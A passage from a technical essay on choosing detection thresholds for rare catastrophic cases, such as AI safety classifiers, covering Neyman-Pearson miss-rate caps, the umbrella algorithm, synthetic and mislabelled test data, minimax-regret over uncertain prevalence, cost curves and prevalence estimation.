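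Capping false alarms is practical because it requires only harmless cases, which are plentiful. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) describes such a procedure for a detector of unsafe content. The procedure sets the threshold from the scores of safe examples alone and bounds how far the real false-alarm rate can exceed the target. With a million safe examples, the excess is at most 0.14 percentage points at 95% confidence. The paper warns that controlling false alarms does not by itself bound the share of unsafe cases missed. A sample of safe examples cannot show whether that share is 2% or 90%.

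Neyman-Pearson classification applies the lemma to detectors that learn from data. It caps the rate of whichever error is worse, which for catastrophes is a missed case. Neyman and Pearson had no fixed view on which error should take priority. They compared the choice to deciding whether it is worse to convict an innocent person or acquit a guilty one, and wrote that the balance "must be left to the investigator".

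The term "type I error" can therefore mean opposite things. In Dudley's lecture notes it means a false alarm, such as telling a healthy person that they are ill. *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (Yao, Rava and colleagues, 2021) defines it as the false-negative rate, so in the paper's disease example it means telling an ill person that they are healthy. The meaning can vary even within a paper. *Bridging Cost-sensitive and Neyman-Pearson Paradigms for Asymmetric Binary Classification* (Li, Tong and Li, 2020) uses it both for a missed tumour and for a genuine email that a spam filter deletes, because each is the worse error in its setting. A commitment in a safety document to keep type I error below 1% may therefore be a limit on misses or on false alarms.

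### Choosing the threshold from a sample

In practice nobody knows the true-case distribution exactly, so the operator has to estimate the threshold from examples. If the operator picks the highest threshold that misses no more than 1% of the true cases in a sample, it will often miss more than 1% in the population. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, tested this method on 1,000 simulated data sets with a cap of 5%, and only about half of the resulting thresholds met the cap in the population from which the data came. Cross-validation, which averages the error over several parts of the data, did no better.

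A threshold that exactly meets the cap on a sample has roughly an even chance of breaking it in use, because the sample's 5% point is about equally likely to lie above or below the population's. Training can add a further bias. Huang (2026), in *Tightening Control in Neyman–Pearson Linear Classification*, showed that a standard kind of learned classifier fails to reach the desired accuracy even on average, and traced this to over-optimism, the tendency of a model to look better on its training data. Li and colleagues simulated the common practice of raising the penalty for the worse error, instead of adjusting the threshold, until the error rate on evaluation data meets the cap. They found that this doesn't reliably control the real error rate either.

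Tong and colleagues proposed a remedy called the umbrella algorithm, because it works with any detector that produces a score. The user chooses a cap α on the miss rate and an accepted chance δ that the cap will fail. For a system that acts on high scores, the steps are:

1. Split the known true cases at random into two halves and hold one half out.
2. Train the detector on the other half together with the harmless cases.
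3. Score the n held-out true cases and sort their scores from lowest to highest.
4. For each rank r, calculate the chance that a threshold at the r-th lowest score would miss more than α of all true cases.
5. Use the highest rank for which this chance is at most δ.

The calculation in step 4 needs no assumption about the shape of the score distribution. Let q be the score below which exactly α of all true cases fall. The threshold breaks the cap if it lies above q, which happens when fewer than r of the held-out scores fall below q. Each held-out score falls below q with probability α, independently of the others, so the number that do follows a binomial distribution:

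chance of breaking the cap = Σ (from j = 0 to r − 1) C(n, j) α^j (1 − α)^(n − j)

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases from n. If several cases can have the same score, the real chance may be lower than this.

With a cap of 1% and 1,000 held-out true cases, the obvious method sets the threshold at the 11th lowest score, so that ten cases, exactly 1%, fall below it. Under the formula, this threshold has a 58% chance of breaking the cap. With δ at 5%, the umbrella algorithm chooses the fifth lowest score, which misses four of the 1,000 cases.

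That safety margin costs false alarms, and the cost is higher in small samples. For the running example with a 1% cap and 95% confidence:

| Held-out true cases | Threshold placed at | Typical threshold | Typical false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | lowest score | 0.17 | 43% |
| 1,000 | 5th lowest score | 0.40 | 34% |
| 10,000 | 84th lowest score | 0.61 | 27% |
| no limit | exact 1% point | 0.67 | 25% |

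An operator with 299 true cases would stop about 180,000 more harmless cases a day than one who knew the distribution exactly.

Other methods guarantee only that the error rate meets its target on average over many possible samples. Conformal prediction, a widely used family of methods for putting error guarantees on a model's outputs, normally works this way. For a target miss rate of 1%, it would set the threshold at the lowest score among 99 held-out true cases. But 37% of such samples would give a threshold that misses more than 1% of true cases, and about 5% would give one that misses more than 3%. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) found the same wide variation in simulations and proposed a guarantee that stays informative when the sample is small. A guarantee that holds only on average is of little use to an organisation that will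 deploy one system, calibrated once.

The guarantee also fails if the operator tries many detectors on the same held-out cases and keeps whichever passes. If twenty detectors all break the cap, and each has an independent 5% chance of passing by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) addresses this problem for guardrails in which a language model judges each case according to a written prompt. The paper notes that existing methods search for the prompt with the best average score and don't guarantee that it meets a cap. It extends the statistical test to remain valid as the search generates new prompts in response to earlier results.

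### How many true cases a cap requires

The lowest held-out score is the most cautious threshold the umbrella algorithm can choose. It breaks the cap only if none of the n scores falls below q, which has probability (1 − α)^n. If that is still above δ, the algorithm has no valid threshold to offer. The minimum number of held-out true cases is therefore

n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

Showing with 95% confidence that a threshold meets a 5% cap on missed cases takes at least 59 true cases. A 1% cap takes 299, and a 0.1% cap takes 2,995. For small caps, the minimum is roughly three divided by the cap. The number of harmless cases does not affect it.

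Collecting this many true cases is much harder for disasters than for spam. In the running example, at a prevalence of 1 in 100,000, reviewers who check 1,000 random cases a day would need about 82 years to find 299 true ones, and the algorithm needs further true cases to train the detector. Tong and colleagues had this problem with data on the onset of state-led mass killings. Only 60 of 6,365 observations preceded one, which left 30 to hold out. They suggested that a 20% cap on misses, with 90% confidence, might be reasonable for political scientists willing to accept false alarms on up to 40% of the other observations. These limits are loose for a warning system, but 50 years of worldwide data contained too few cases to set much stricter ones.

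A looser cap or less confidence reduces the minimum number of held-out cases. *Tensor Neyman-Pearson Classification* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the umbrella algorithm with defaults of 10% for both the cap and the chance of exceeding it, for which 22 held-out cases are enough. These defaults offer little reassurance for catastrophic harms, because the system may miss a tenth of all attempts and has a one in ten chance of missing more.

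Another way to manage with fewer cases is to assume the shape of the distribution. Tong, Xia and colleagues (2020), in *Neyman-Pearson classification*, describe a lung cancer data set with 31 cases of the rarer type, about half the 59 that the umbrella algorithm would need to hold out. They assume that both classes follow bell curves with the same spread, estimate the centre and spread of the scores in the class that matters more, and add a margin for the uncertainty in each estimate. This removes the fixed minimum number of cases. In the running example, a standard method based on the same idea could meet a 1% cap with 95% confidence from 30 true cases, with a threshold of about −0.06 and a false-alarm rate of about 53%.

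The assumption matters most in the lower tail, where a small sample has almost no data. Suppose one true case in twenty is disguised so well that it scores like a harmless case. About a fifth of samples of 30 would contain no disguised case at all. The threshold of −0.06 would then miss about 2.5% of true cases instead of 1%, and nothing in the sample would reveal the problem. A sample of 299 would almost certainly include several disguised cases, and the umbrella algorithm would lower the threshold in response.

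Wang, Xia and colleagues (2024), in *Non-splitting Neyman-Pearson Classifiers*, compared the false-alarm rates of different methods on a small simulated problem. They drew 50 cases of each class from bell curves and set a 5% cap on missed cases, with 90% confidence. An ideal rule based on the true curves would have a false-alarm rate of about 33%. The umbrella algorithm, with 90% of the true cases held out, averaged 61%. The earlier method of Tong, Xia and colleagues missed only 0.4% of true cases, far below the cap, but flagged 76% of harmless ones. A new method that uses every case for both training and thresholding lowered the false-alarm rate to 45%. It also did well on some real data, including a spam data set whose features were far from bell-shaped, but its guarantee still depends on the bell-curve model.

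### When every test case is synthetic

For some catastrophes, such as someone using an AI model to build a working biological weapon, developers of safeguards have no real conversations to test on, let alone 299. They can ask experts to write such conversations or have a model generate them, then use these as the held-out cases for the umbrella algorithm. The resulting guarantee covers only future cases drawn in the same way as the held-out cases. Developers can't use the binomial formula to check whether real attackers' conversations resemble them.

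Even a small difference between synthetic and real cases can push the real miss rate well above the cap. Suppose that synthetic true cases in the running example have a mean score of 3.5, half a standard deviation above the real ones, because their writers state the harmful purpose a little too plainly. Capping missed synthetic cases at 1% then gives a threshold of 1.17, which misses 3.4% of real cases. If the synthetic mean is 4, the real miss rate is 9.2%. Adding more synthetic cases makes the threshold estimate more precise but doesn't correct the error. If synthetic cases were harder to detect than real ones, the real miss rate would stay under the cap, but there would be more false alarms. Test writers should therefore aim for difficult cases, though they may not know what attackers would find easy to hide.

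The cases must also be independent. Three hundred paraphrases of ten scenarios contain much less information than 300 separate scenarios, and Tong and colleagues list the need for independent cases from a single distribution as a limitation of their algorithm. Kinds of attack that no test writer thought of are a bigger problem. If they make up 5% of real attempts and the detector misses them all, the overall miss rate is at least 5%, whatever the test showed.

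*Synthetic-Powered Predictive Inference* (2025) offers a partial solution for conformal prediction when real data are scarce. It combines a few real examples with many synthetic ones and keeps a valid guarantee even if the synthetic ones are unrealistic. When the real and synthetic examples have similar scores, the results become considerably more informative. But the guarantee still depends on having some real examples. Without any, an operator can justify a miss rate only for a described set of tests.

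### When some of the labels are wrong

Even a collection of real cases may contain wrong labels. Yao and colleagues cite an estimate that about 5% of labels in real databases are incorrect, and they study what happens when the umbrella algorithm does not correct for these errors. They find that the cap still holds but the false-alarm rate can rise steeply, because harmless cases labelled as true tend to have low scores and the algorithm lowers the threshold to catch them.

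In the paper's main example, 15% of the cases labelled as the important class belong to the other one, and the miss rate is capped at 5%. With correct labels, the false-alarm rate would be 36%. With the mislabelled data, the threshold shifts enough to cut the miss rate to 0.6% and raise the false-alarm rate to 70%. The running example is more sensitive because its cap is tighter. If 5% of the cases labelled true are actually harmless, capping misses at 1% of the labelled cases lowers the threshold to about −0.85, and the system flags 80% of harmless cases instead of 25%.

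Yao and colleagues corrected for this with an adjusted version of the algorithm, which requires experts to set a lower bound on the level of labelling error. Using their best estimate instead would be unsafe, because an estimate that is too high makes the algorithm overcorrect and exceed the cap on missed cases. The experts must therefore err on the low side, which leaves some excess false alarms.

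The conclusion that the cap still holds when some labels are wrong depends on Yao and colleagues' assumption that, within each class, a case's chance of being mislabelled is unrelated to its features. Screening data often violate this assumption, since an organisation may know only about the true cases that its current system caught. Suppose the operator in the running example sets a 1% cap using only the true cases that scored above the existing threshold of 1.5. The new threshold is 1.57, and the real miss rate is 7.6%. True cases that scored below 1.5 would have lowered the new threshold, but they were missing from the data because the old system had not caught them.

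### Whether a cap avoids the question of prevalence

The case for a cap rests largely on its independence from prevalence. For the error rates this is correct: the miss rate stays at 1% whether true cases arrive hourly or once a decade, as long as their scores keep the same distribution. It is not correct for the harm. The expected number of misses is the cap multiplied by the prevalence and the number of cases, so a fixed cap allows more misses whenever true cases become more common. With the cost ratio at 100,000:

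| Prevalence | Expected misses with a 1% cap | Daily loss with a 1% cap | Lowest possible daily loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 1 every 1,000 days | 250,000 | 6,300 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 every 10 days | 260,000 | 134,000 |
| 1 in 8,400 | 1.2 a day | 369,000 | 369,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 a day | 1,250,000 | 634,000 |

The alarms are a waste at the lowest prevalence, since having no detector would lose only 10,000 units a day. At the highest prevalence, the operator misses ten true cases a day even when it meets the cap.

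An operator who cares about the number of catastrophes could instead cap the expected number of misses at one a year, but the threshold then depends on the prevalence again. At a prevalence of 1 in 10 million, this cap allows a miss rate of 2.7%, which means flagging 14% of harmless cases. At 1 in 100,000, it allows a miss rate of only 0.027%, which means flagging 68% of harmless cases. The umbrella algorithm would also need nearly 11,000 held-out true cases to confirm that miss rate.

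In a companion paper, *The testing of statistical hypotheses in relation to probabilities a priori*, Neyman and Pearson (1933) asked which useful statements about a test would remain true whatever the prior probabilities were. Statements about its error rates would, but the choice of a cap depends on the prior probabilities, because every cap implies a number of false alarms worth accepting to avoid one missed case.

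Like the expected-cost rule, the Neyman-Pearson rule acts above some cut-off on the likelihood ratio, and Li and colleagues note that costs and caps correspond one to one when the distributions are known. So any cap also minimizes expected cost for some combination of prevalence and cost ratio. A 1% cap in the running example means acting at a likelihood ratio of 0.084. With a cost ratio of 100,000, that policy minimizes expected cost only if about 1 case in 8,400 is true. If the operator believes the prevalence is 1 in 100,000, the same cap implies that one miss is as bad as 1.2 million false alarms. At a prevalence of 1 in 10 million, it implies that one miss is as bad as 119 million false alarms.

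An exercise in Dudley's notes illustrates the correspondence. A disease affects 1% of people, missing it costs $600,000, and a false alarm costs $500. Readings for healthy people centre on 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and readings for ill people centre on 5 with a standard deviation of 1. The cheapest policy is to act on readings above about 2.67, which misses 1.0% of ill people. A clinic that capped misses at 1% without putting a price on illness would choose the same threshold. If the disease later became ten times rarer, the clinic would keep its threshold, and the implied cost of a miss would rise from 1,200 false alarms to about 12,000 even though nobody had decided to change it.

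A fixed cap therefore gives each miss less weight as true cases become more common, as in a crisis. That weight should not fall if a miss is at least as harmful in a crisis as in quiet times.

### Why an operator might still prefer a cap

Tong, Xia and colleagues defend the cap when people can't agree on costs or think it morally unacceptable to weigh them against benefits. Li and colleagues add that most users cannot express the two errors as real-world costs, and that many studies have set these costs arbitrarily. The moral argument is weaker, because a clinic with a 1% cap still trades missed illness against false alarms, even if it never calculates the rate of exchange. Caps can be arbitrary too, as Dudley notes that statisticians chose the conventional levels of 5%, 1% and 0.1% "rather arbitrarily" in the first half of the 20th century.

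The stronger argument for a cap is practical. A company and its regulator may never agree on how many false alarms are acceptable to prevent one pandemic, but they can agree that a safeguard should miss no more than 1% of a defined set of attacks. An outside auditor can also test whether the safeguard meets that cap, whereas no similar test exists for a cost ratio. If the auditor runs 299 secret test cases, drawn independently from the agreed set, and the safeguard catches all of them, the auditor can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 1%.

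The smallest possible audit often fails good systems, though. A safeguard that misses 0.5% of cases is well within the cap but would fail the 299-case test 78% of the time, and one that misses 0.1% would still fail it 26% of the time. To pass reliably, a developer must either aim for a miss rate far below the cap, which causes more false alarms, or use a larger test that allows some misses.

Passing the audit also doesn't show that 1% was a sensible cap. To check this, the operator can publish the implied price next to the cap and ask over what range of prevalences that price is tolerable. In the running example, with the cost ratio at 100,000, the loss under the 1% cap is at most about twice the minimum for any prevalence between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. At a prevalence of 1 in 10 million, it is about 40 times the minimum.

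## Setting the threshold for a range of possible prevalences

An operator who cannot settle on one prevalence may still be willing to give a range, such as 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1,000. Minimax, minimax restricted to an interval, and minimax regret are three rules for choosing a threshold based on its performance across a range of prevalences. They give very different thresholds in the running example, and the reasons are easiest to see on a graph of loss against prevalence.

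### A straight line for each threshold

Fixing the threshold also fixes the false-alarm rate f and the miss rate m. With N cases a day and a cost ratio of R, the expected daily loss is then

N × [f(1 − π) + mRπ]

Only the prevalence π can still vary, so the graph is a straight line. It runs from Nf, when every case is harmless, to NmR, when every case is true. For a threshold of 1.5 in the running example, it rises from 66,800 units a day to 6.7 billion.

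The lowest achievable loss follows a curve instead, because the best threshold changes with the prevalence. This curve is the lower edge of all the straight lines. It is concave, meaning that a straight line between two of its points never rises above it. To see why, suppose the prevalence is 1 in 10 million on half of all days and 1 in 1,000 on the rest. An operator who knows which kind of day it is can use a different threshold for each, so their average loss is never higher than that of an operator who doesn't know and has to use one threshold for both.

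Wang and Tang (2012), in *Minimax Classifier for Uncertain Costs*, describe each threshold's line as a tangent to this curve. The line touches the curve at the prevalence for which the threshold is best and lies above it everywhere else. The line for a threshold of 1.5 touches the curve at a prevalence of 1 in 100,000. At 1 in 1,000, the line is at 6.75 million and the curve is at 634,000.

### Minimax over every prevalence

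The minimax rule picks the threshold whose highest possible loss is as low as possible. A sloping line is highest at one of its ends. Moving the threshold lowers that end and raises the other, so the best the operator can do is to make the two ends level. That happens when

f = m × R

The rule therefore makes the two error rates equal after weighting each by the loss that error causes. The expected loss is then the same at every prevalence, so its line is flat and touches the curve at the curve's peak.

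If a miss were no worse than a false alarm, the minimax threshold in the running example would be 1.5, a reasonable choice that makes both error rates 6.7%. But with the cost ratio at 100,000, the false-alarm rate has to be 100,000 times the miss rate, so the threshold drops to −1.29 and the system flags 90% of harmless cases. The detector is then nearly useless, because the system loses 901,000 units a day at every prevalence, while flagging every case without looking at its score would never lose more than 1,000,000.

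The curve peaks at a prevalence of about 1 in 24, or 41,000 true cases a day, which explains this result. The minimax operator therefore behaves like someone who is sure that 4% of all cases are attempts at catastrophe, even if nobody believes this.

Minimax can be just as extreme in the other direction. Alaiz-Rodríguez, Guerrero-Curieses and Cid-Sueiro (2007), in *Minimax Regret Classifier for Imprecise Class Distributions*, give the example of a marketing campaign. The worst case is that there are no potential customers, so a company that follows minimax may contact nobody.

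### Regret, and a limited range

Alaiz-Rodríguez and colleagues propose judging a threshold by its regret, which is its loss minus the lowest loss achievable at the same prevalence. On the graph, regret is the vertical gap between the threshold's line and the curve. The minimax-regret rule is to choose the threshold whose largest gap is smallest. A large loss then counts against a threshold only if another threshold would have avoided it.

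On its own, this changes nothing in the running example. Regret is the gap between a straight line and a concave curve, and it widens on either side of the point where they touch, so it is largest at one end of the range. If the range includes every prevalence, the lowest achievable loss is zero at both ends, because the operator could flag nothing when every case is harmless and everything when every case is true. Regret at the ends therefore equals loss, and the answer is again −1.29. Alaiz-Rodríguez and colleagues show that the two rules always agree when correct decisions carry the same loss in every class.

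Limiting the range makes a much larger difference. Suppose the prevalence is between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 1,000. Interval minimax picks the threshold with the smallest worst-case loss within those limits. The curve is still rising at 1 in 1,000, so the worst case is the upper end, and the rule uses the best threshold for that prevalence, regardless of the lower end. This threshold is −0.04, which flags 51% of harmless cases and misses 0.12% of true ones.

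Minimax regret takes both ends into account by making the regret at each the same. The lowest achievable loss is 6,300 units a day at the lower end and 634,000 at the upper end. A threshold of 0.50 loses 307,000 and 935,000 respectively, which is about 301,000 more than necessary in both cases. It flags 31% of harmless cases and misses 0.63% of true ones. The daily losses compare as follows, with the largest regret taken over the interval:

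| Rule and threshold | Loss at 1 in 10 million | Loss at 1 in 100,000 | Loss at 1 in 1,000 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost at 1 in 100,000 (1.50) | 67,500 | 134,000 | 6,750,000 | 6,110,000 |
| 1% cap on misses (0.67) | 250,000 | 260,000 | 1,250,000 | 616,000 |
| Minimax regret on the interval (0.50) | 307,000 | 313,000 | 935,000 | 301,000 |
| Interval minimax (−0.04) | 514,000 | 515,000 | 634,000 | 508,000 |
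| Minimax over every prevalence (−1.29) | 901,000 | 901,000 | 901,000 | 895,000 |
| Lowest achievable | 6,300 | 134,000 | 634,000 | 0 |

Interval minimax causes about 207,000 more false alarms a day than minimax regret. At a prevalence of 1 in 1,000, those extra alarms prevent five misses a day, which justifies them at this cost ratio. At 1 in 10 million, they prevent about one miss every five years. The choice between the two rules therefore depends on how plausible the operator finds the upper end of the interval, though that judgement is not an explicit input to either rule.

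Minimax regret still takes a lot of labor. At five minutes per alarm, 307,000 false alarms a day would occupy about 3,200 people. If the prevalence is below about 1 in 320,000, the operator would lose less with no detector, and the interval extends far below that. An operator who follows the rule accepts this waste to limit regret if the prevalence is near the top of the interval.

### Tests on real data

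Alaiz-Rodríguez and colleagues built their rule into the training of neural networks. After each round of training, their algorithm measures how much each class's average loss exceeds the loss assigned to a correct decision. It then raises the assumed share of the class with the larger excess and gives that class more weight in the next round. The process settles near the point where the excesses are equal, which is the minimax-regret solution.

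They compared this method with three others on eight data sets, covering credit, insurance, DNA, page layouts, skin disease and handwritten digits. A standard network took the class shares in the training data as correct, a second network treated all classes as equally common, and a third followed ordinary minimax. The differences are clearest in the insurance data, which has 9,822 records, 6% of them in the rarer class. Acting on a member of that class earns 17 units, and acting on anyone else loses 1. The largest regret per case, over all possible class shares, was 2.78 for the standard network, 0.99 for the one with equal classes, 0.92 for minimax regret and 16.32 for minimax. Minimax kept its worst loss to 0.02 by rarely acting, so it gave up nearly the whole gain of 17 when the rarer class turned out to be common.

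Treating the classes as equally common is a popular precaution. It did almost as well as minimax regret on the insurance data, but on three of the other data sets (German credit, DNA and skin disease) it had a larger maximum regret than the standard network, which took no precaution.

A second set of experiments limited the range of class shares. On the insurance data, where the rarer class could make up between 3% and 85% of cases, the largest regret was 2.33 for the standard network and 0.77 for the minimax regret version designed for every possible share. Designing that version for the limited range lowered its largest regret to 0.17. On Australian credit data, the version designed for every share had a regret of 0.64 within the limited range, against 0.03 for the standard network. Designing for too wide a range can therefore produce more regret than relying on the training data.

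*Box-Constrained Optimization for Minimax Supervised Learning* (Gilet, Barbosa and Fillatre, 2021) presents a version of interval minimax for several classes. Experts set a lower and an upper bound on the share of each class, and these bounds together form a "box". The method sorts cases into a finite number of profiles and counts how often each profile occurs in each class. An algorithm then searches the box for the least favourable shares, which are those where the lowest achievable loss is greatest. At each step it calculates the average loss in each class under the best rule for the current shares, moves the shares towards the classes with larger losses, and brings them back inside the box if they have left it. The final classifier is the best one for the least favourable shares.

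Gilet and colleagues illustrate the method on 3,658 patients from the Framingham heart study, 15% of whom developed coronary heart disease within ten years. Their classifier predicts the disease from 15 clinical and biological features. It is intended as a compromise between the ordinary classifier, which neglects the rarer class, and full minimax, whose overall error can be too high. The longer paper on the method, *Discrete Box-Constrained Minimax Classifier for Uncertain and Imbalanced Class Proportions*, reports that in tests on several databases it tended to balance the losses between classes without being too pessimistic.

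These results confirm that limiting the range helps, but they come from conditions much easier than those of rare catastrophes. The heart study experiment assigns the same cost to both types of error, the case in which minimax is least extreme. Alaiz-Rodríguez and colleagues chose some of the costs by hand, and the rarest class in their experiments made up about 1% of cases.

### Comparing detectors before fixing a prevalence

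An organisation choosing among several detectors can rule out some options without knowing the prevalence. It can plot every available threshold of each detector as a point on a single ROC graph and draw the ROC convex hull, which is the line a string would follow if stretched over the top of the points. It can discard any point below the hull, because that point is never the best option, whatever the prevalence and the relative harm of misses and false alarms.

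The slopes of the hull show when each remaining point is best. Two neighbouring points on the hull have the same expected cost when the slope between them equals (1 − π)/(πR), the right-hand side of the expected-cost rule. In *Cost Curves*, Drummond and Holte (2005) give an example of a point between segments with slopes of 1.5 and 2.4. That point has the lowest expected cost only if (1 − π)/(πR) is between 1.5 and 2.4.

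In the running example, the matching slope falls from 100 at a prevalence of 1 in 10 million to 0.01 at 1 in 1,000. Slopes are hard to judge by eye, and slopes this steep or shallow are almost impossible to tell apart from vertical or horizontal lines.

Drummond and Holte designed cost curves to avoid this difficulty. The horizontal axis combines prevalence and cost in one number between 0 and 1:

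x = πR / (πR + 1 − π)

The vertical axis shows the expected cost as a fraction of what the operator would lose by getting every case wrong. Each threshold is a straight line from its false-alarm rate at the left edge to its miss rate at the right edge. The lower edge of all the lines corresponds to the ROC convex hull, and its height at any x is the lowest expected cost that any of the thresholds achieves there. Two diagonal lines represent flagging nothing and flagging everything, and a detector is worth using only where its line is below both.

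That check can show that a detector does worse than a trivial policy. Drummond and Holte approximately reproduced part of a published comparison of training methods on sonar data. The comparison had used cost ratios of up to 10 to 1, but at 5 to 1 and 10 to 1, putting every case in the same class would have had a lower expected cost than using any of the detectors. In the running example, a threshold of 1.5 beats both trivial policies only at prevalences between about 1 in 1.4 million and 1 in 7,200. Above that range, flagging everything would have a lower expected cost.

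Analysts have used an extension of cost curves to study the inspection of shipping containers at Canada's ports. They found that even a basic predictive model would make the border agency's risk assessment more efficient, whatever the prevalence and the costs. When one method does better across the whole range, the comparison doesn't require an estimate of smuggling. Choosing the model's threshold is harder. *Two-stage Approach for Unbalanced Classification with Time-varying Decision Boundary* (2010) reports that two million containers arrive at Canadian ports each year, and that the agency uses a predictive model to pick out those likely to contain drugs or weapons. The paper proposes a two-stage method because the best boundary between high-risk and other containers may change over time.

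Cost curves can also mislead someone looking for a safe threshold, because they show cost as a share of a maximum that changes with prevalence. In the running example, that maximum grows from about 1 million units a day at a prevalence of 1 in 10 million to 101 million at 1 in 1,000. The line for a threshold of 1.5 is flat at 6.7% of the maximum, which makes it look like the minimax choice, but the actual loss rises from 67,500 units a day to 6.75 million over that range. Drummond and Holte warn that a cost curve supports no statement about absolute cost.

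Wang and Tang identify a related mistake, which is to treat uncertainty about prevalence and uncertainty about cost in the same way because the formula for expected loss multiplies the two. The shares of true and harmless cases must add up to one, but costs have no such limit. If only the cost of a miss is uncertain, the highest credible cost is the worst case for every threshold, so minimax uses that cost.

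### When the ends of the interval are guesses

An obvious objection to interval rules is that an operator who doesn't know the prevalence doesn't know its limits either. Moving each end of the interval tenfold shows how much this matters:

| Interval | Minimax-regret threshold | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | Interval-minimax threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1,000 | 0.50 | 31% | 0.63% | −0.04 |
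| 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1,000 | 0.51 | 31% | 0.63% | −0.04 |
| 1 in 1 million to 1 in 1,000 | 0.49 | 31% | 0.60% | −0.04 |
| 1 in 10 million to 1 in 10,000 | 1.18 | 12% | 3.4% | 0.73 |
| 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 | −0.14 | 55% | 0.09% | −0.81 |

The objection is weak for the lower end of the range. Even a lower limit of zero would give a minimax-regret threshold of 0.51, because nearly all the loss at very low prevalences comes from false alarms, and their number barely changes with prevalence. The objection is serious for the upper end. Changing the upper limit tenfold moves the minimax-regret threshold by 0.64 to 0.67, almost as much as it moves the interval-minimax threshold (0.77).

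Setting the upper end too low is a worse mistake than setting it too high. If the operator assumes a limit of 1 in 1,000 and the prevalence is really 1 in 100, the threshold of 0.50 loses 6.6 million units a day, when a loss of 853,000 was achievable. Assuming a limit of 1 in 100 would have kept the loss to 1.4 million. However, the higher limit produces about 248,000 extra false alarms a day, even if true cases never become that common.

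The limits can also stop representing beliefs about prevalence. Gilet and colleagues suggest that experts tighten or widen the box if the results don't satisfy them. This is convenient for tuning a classifier, but an operator who narrows the interval because there are too many alarms has changed the acceptable trade-off between errors. An auditor who sees only the final interval would mistake that decision for a finding about prevalence. Recording the limits and the reasons for them before calculating any threshold would make such changes visible.

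The operator can also replace the limits with a rough probability distribution, an approach that Drummond and Holte credit to Adams and Hand. Each threshold's loss is a straight line in prevalence, so only the mean of the distribution affects the choice. If the operator considers every tenfold step between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 1,000 equally likely, the mean is about 1 in 9,200 and the best threshold is 0.71. If the operator instead considers every value in the interval equally likely, the mean is about 1 in 2,000 and the best threshold is 0.20. Either distribution could be used to express ignorance about the prevalence, but the first threshold flags 24% of harmless cases and the second flags 42%.

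An operator who uses minimax regret does not have to choose between such distributions, but the resulting threshold of 0.50 is the one they would choose if their distribution had a mean of about 1 in 5,000. Publishing this implied mean would let others judge whether it is credible. It depends almost entirely on the upper end of the interval, so evidence about that end is the most valuable. Under minimax regret, ruling out prevalences above 1 in 10,000 would prevent about 188,000 false alarms a day, while ruling out those below 1 in a million would barely change the threshold.

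## What data can reveal about a very low prevalence

The cheapest evidence about the upper end of the interval comes from checking random cases by hand. Suppose reviewers check n cases and find no true ones. If the prevalence is π, the chance of that result is (1 − π)^n. The 95% upper bound is the prevalence at which this chance falls to 5%, so n × ln(1 − π) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small π, ln(1 − π) is almost exactly −π, which gives

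upper bound ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, reviewers must check about 30,000 random cases without finding a true one to rule out prevalences above 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence. The same rule set the minimum number of test cases for a cap on misses. At five minutes per case, the review takes one person about 310 eight-hour days. Under minimax regret, lowering the upper limit on prevalence to 1 in 10,000 would then save the work of nearly 2,000 people every day. If the prevalence is really 1 in 100,000, there is a 74% chance that the sample will contain no true case.

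The rule gives no lower bound, because a prevalence of zero would also produce an empty sample. Its upper bound, 3/n, should not be read as an estimate. Drug regulators ask companies to use 3/n for side effects that never appeared in trials, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that this can make some of those side effects look more frequent than they are. In the running example, an empty sample of 1,000 cases gives a bound of 0.3%, which is 300 times a prevalence of 1 in 100,000. An operator who put that bound into the expected-cost rule would flag 66% of harmless cases simply because the sample was small.

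The bound applies only to the period in which the reviewers drew the sample, so a sample from a quiet month can't bound the prevalence during a crisis. It also assumes that reviewers recognise every true case they see. If they recognise only half, the bound doubles to 6/n. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises anyone reading a report of zero events to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked.

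### Working back from the alarm rate

Checking cases by hand is slow, whereas the system counts its own alarms for free. Rogan and Gladen showed in 1978 how to work back from the share of positive tests to the prevalence, and Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, give the derivation. Alarms come from true cases that the detector catches and from harmless cases that it flags:

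alarm rate = detection rate × π + false-alarm rate × (1 − π)

Solving for π gives

π = (alarm rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Edwards and colleagues estimated HIV prevalence from tests of 225 pregnant women in East Africa, 12 of whom (5.3%) tested positive. In a separate validation study, the test had detected 94.1% of women with HIV and given false positives for 3.1% of women without it. After correction for these error rates, the estimated prevalence was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so it could not be distinguished from zero. Most of the uncertainty came from the false-positive rate, which was estimated from only 32 women without HIV, one of whom tested positive.

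A disputed antibody survey in Santa Clara County, California, had the same weakness on a larger scale. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, 50 of 3,330 people tested positive, a raw rate of 1.5%. The survey's revised analysis put the prevalence at 0.7% to 1.8%. *Estimation of Covid-19 Prevalence from Serology Tests* (2020) found that such results hold up only if the test's actual false-alarm rate was close to the measured 0.5%. *Bayesian Beta-Binomial Prevalence Estimation Using an Imperfect Test* (2020) estimated the prevalence at 1.89%, with an interval from 0.09% to 3.51%.

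For rarer cases the method breaks down. In the running example, with a threshold of 1.5, harmless cases alone would set off about 66,800 alarms a day. A prevalence of 1 in 100,000 adds about nine, while the daily count varies by chance with a standard deviation of 250. Averaging over many days reduces that noise, but it does nothing about an error in the assumed false-alarm rate. With r labelled harmless cases, the standard error that this rate contributes to the estimated prevalence is

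√[f(1 − f)/r] / (detection rate − f)

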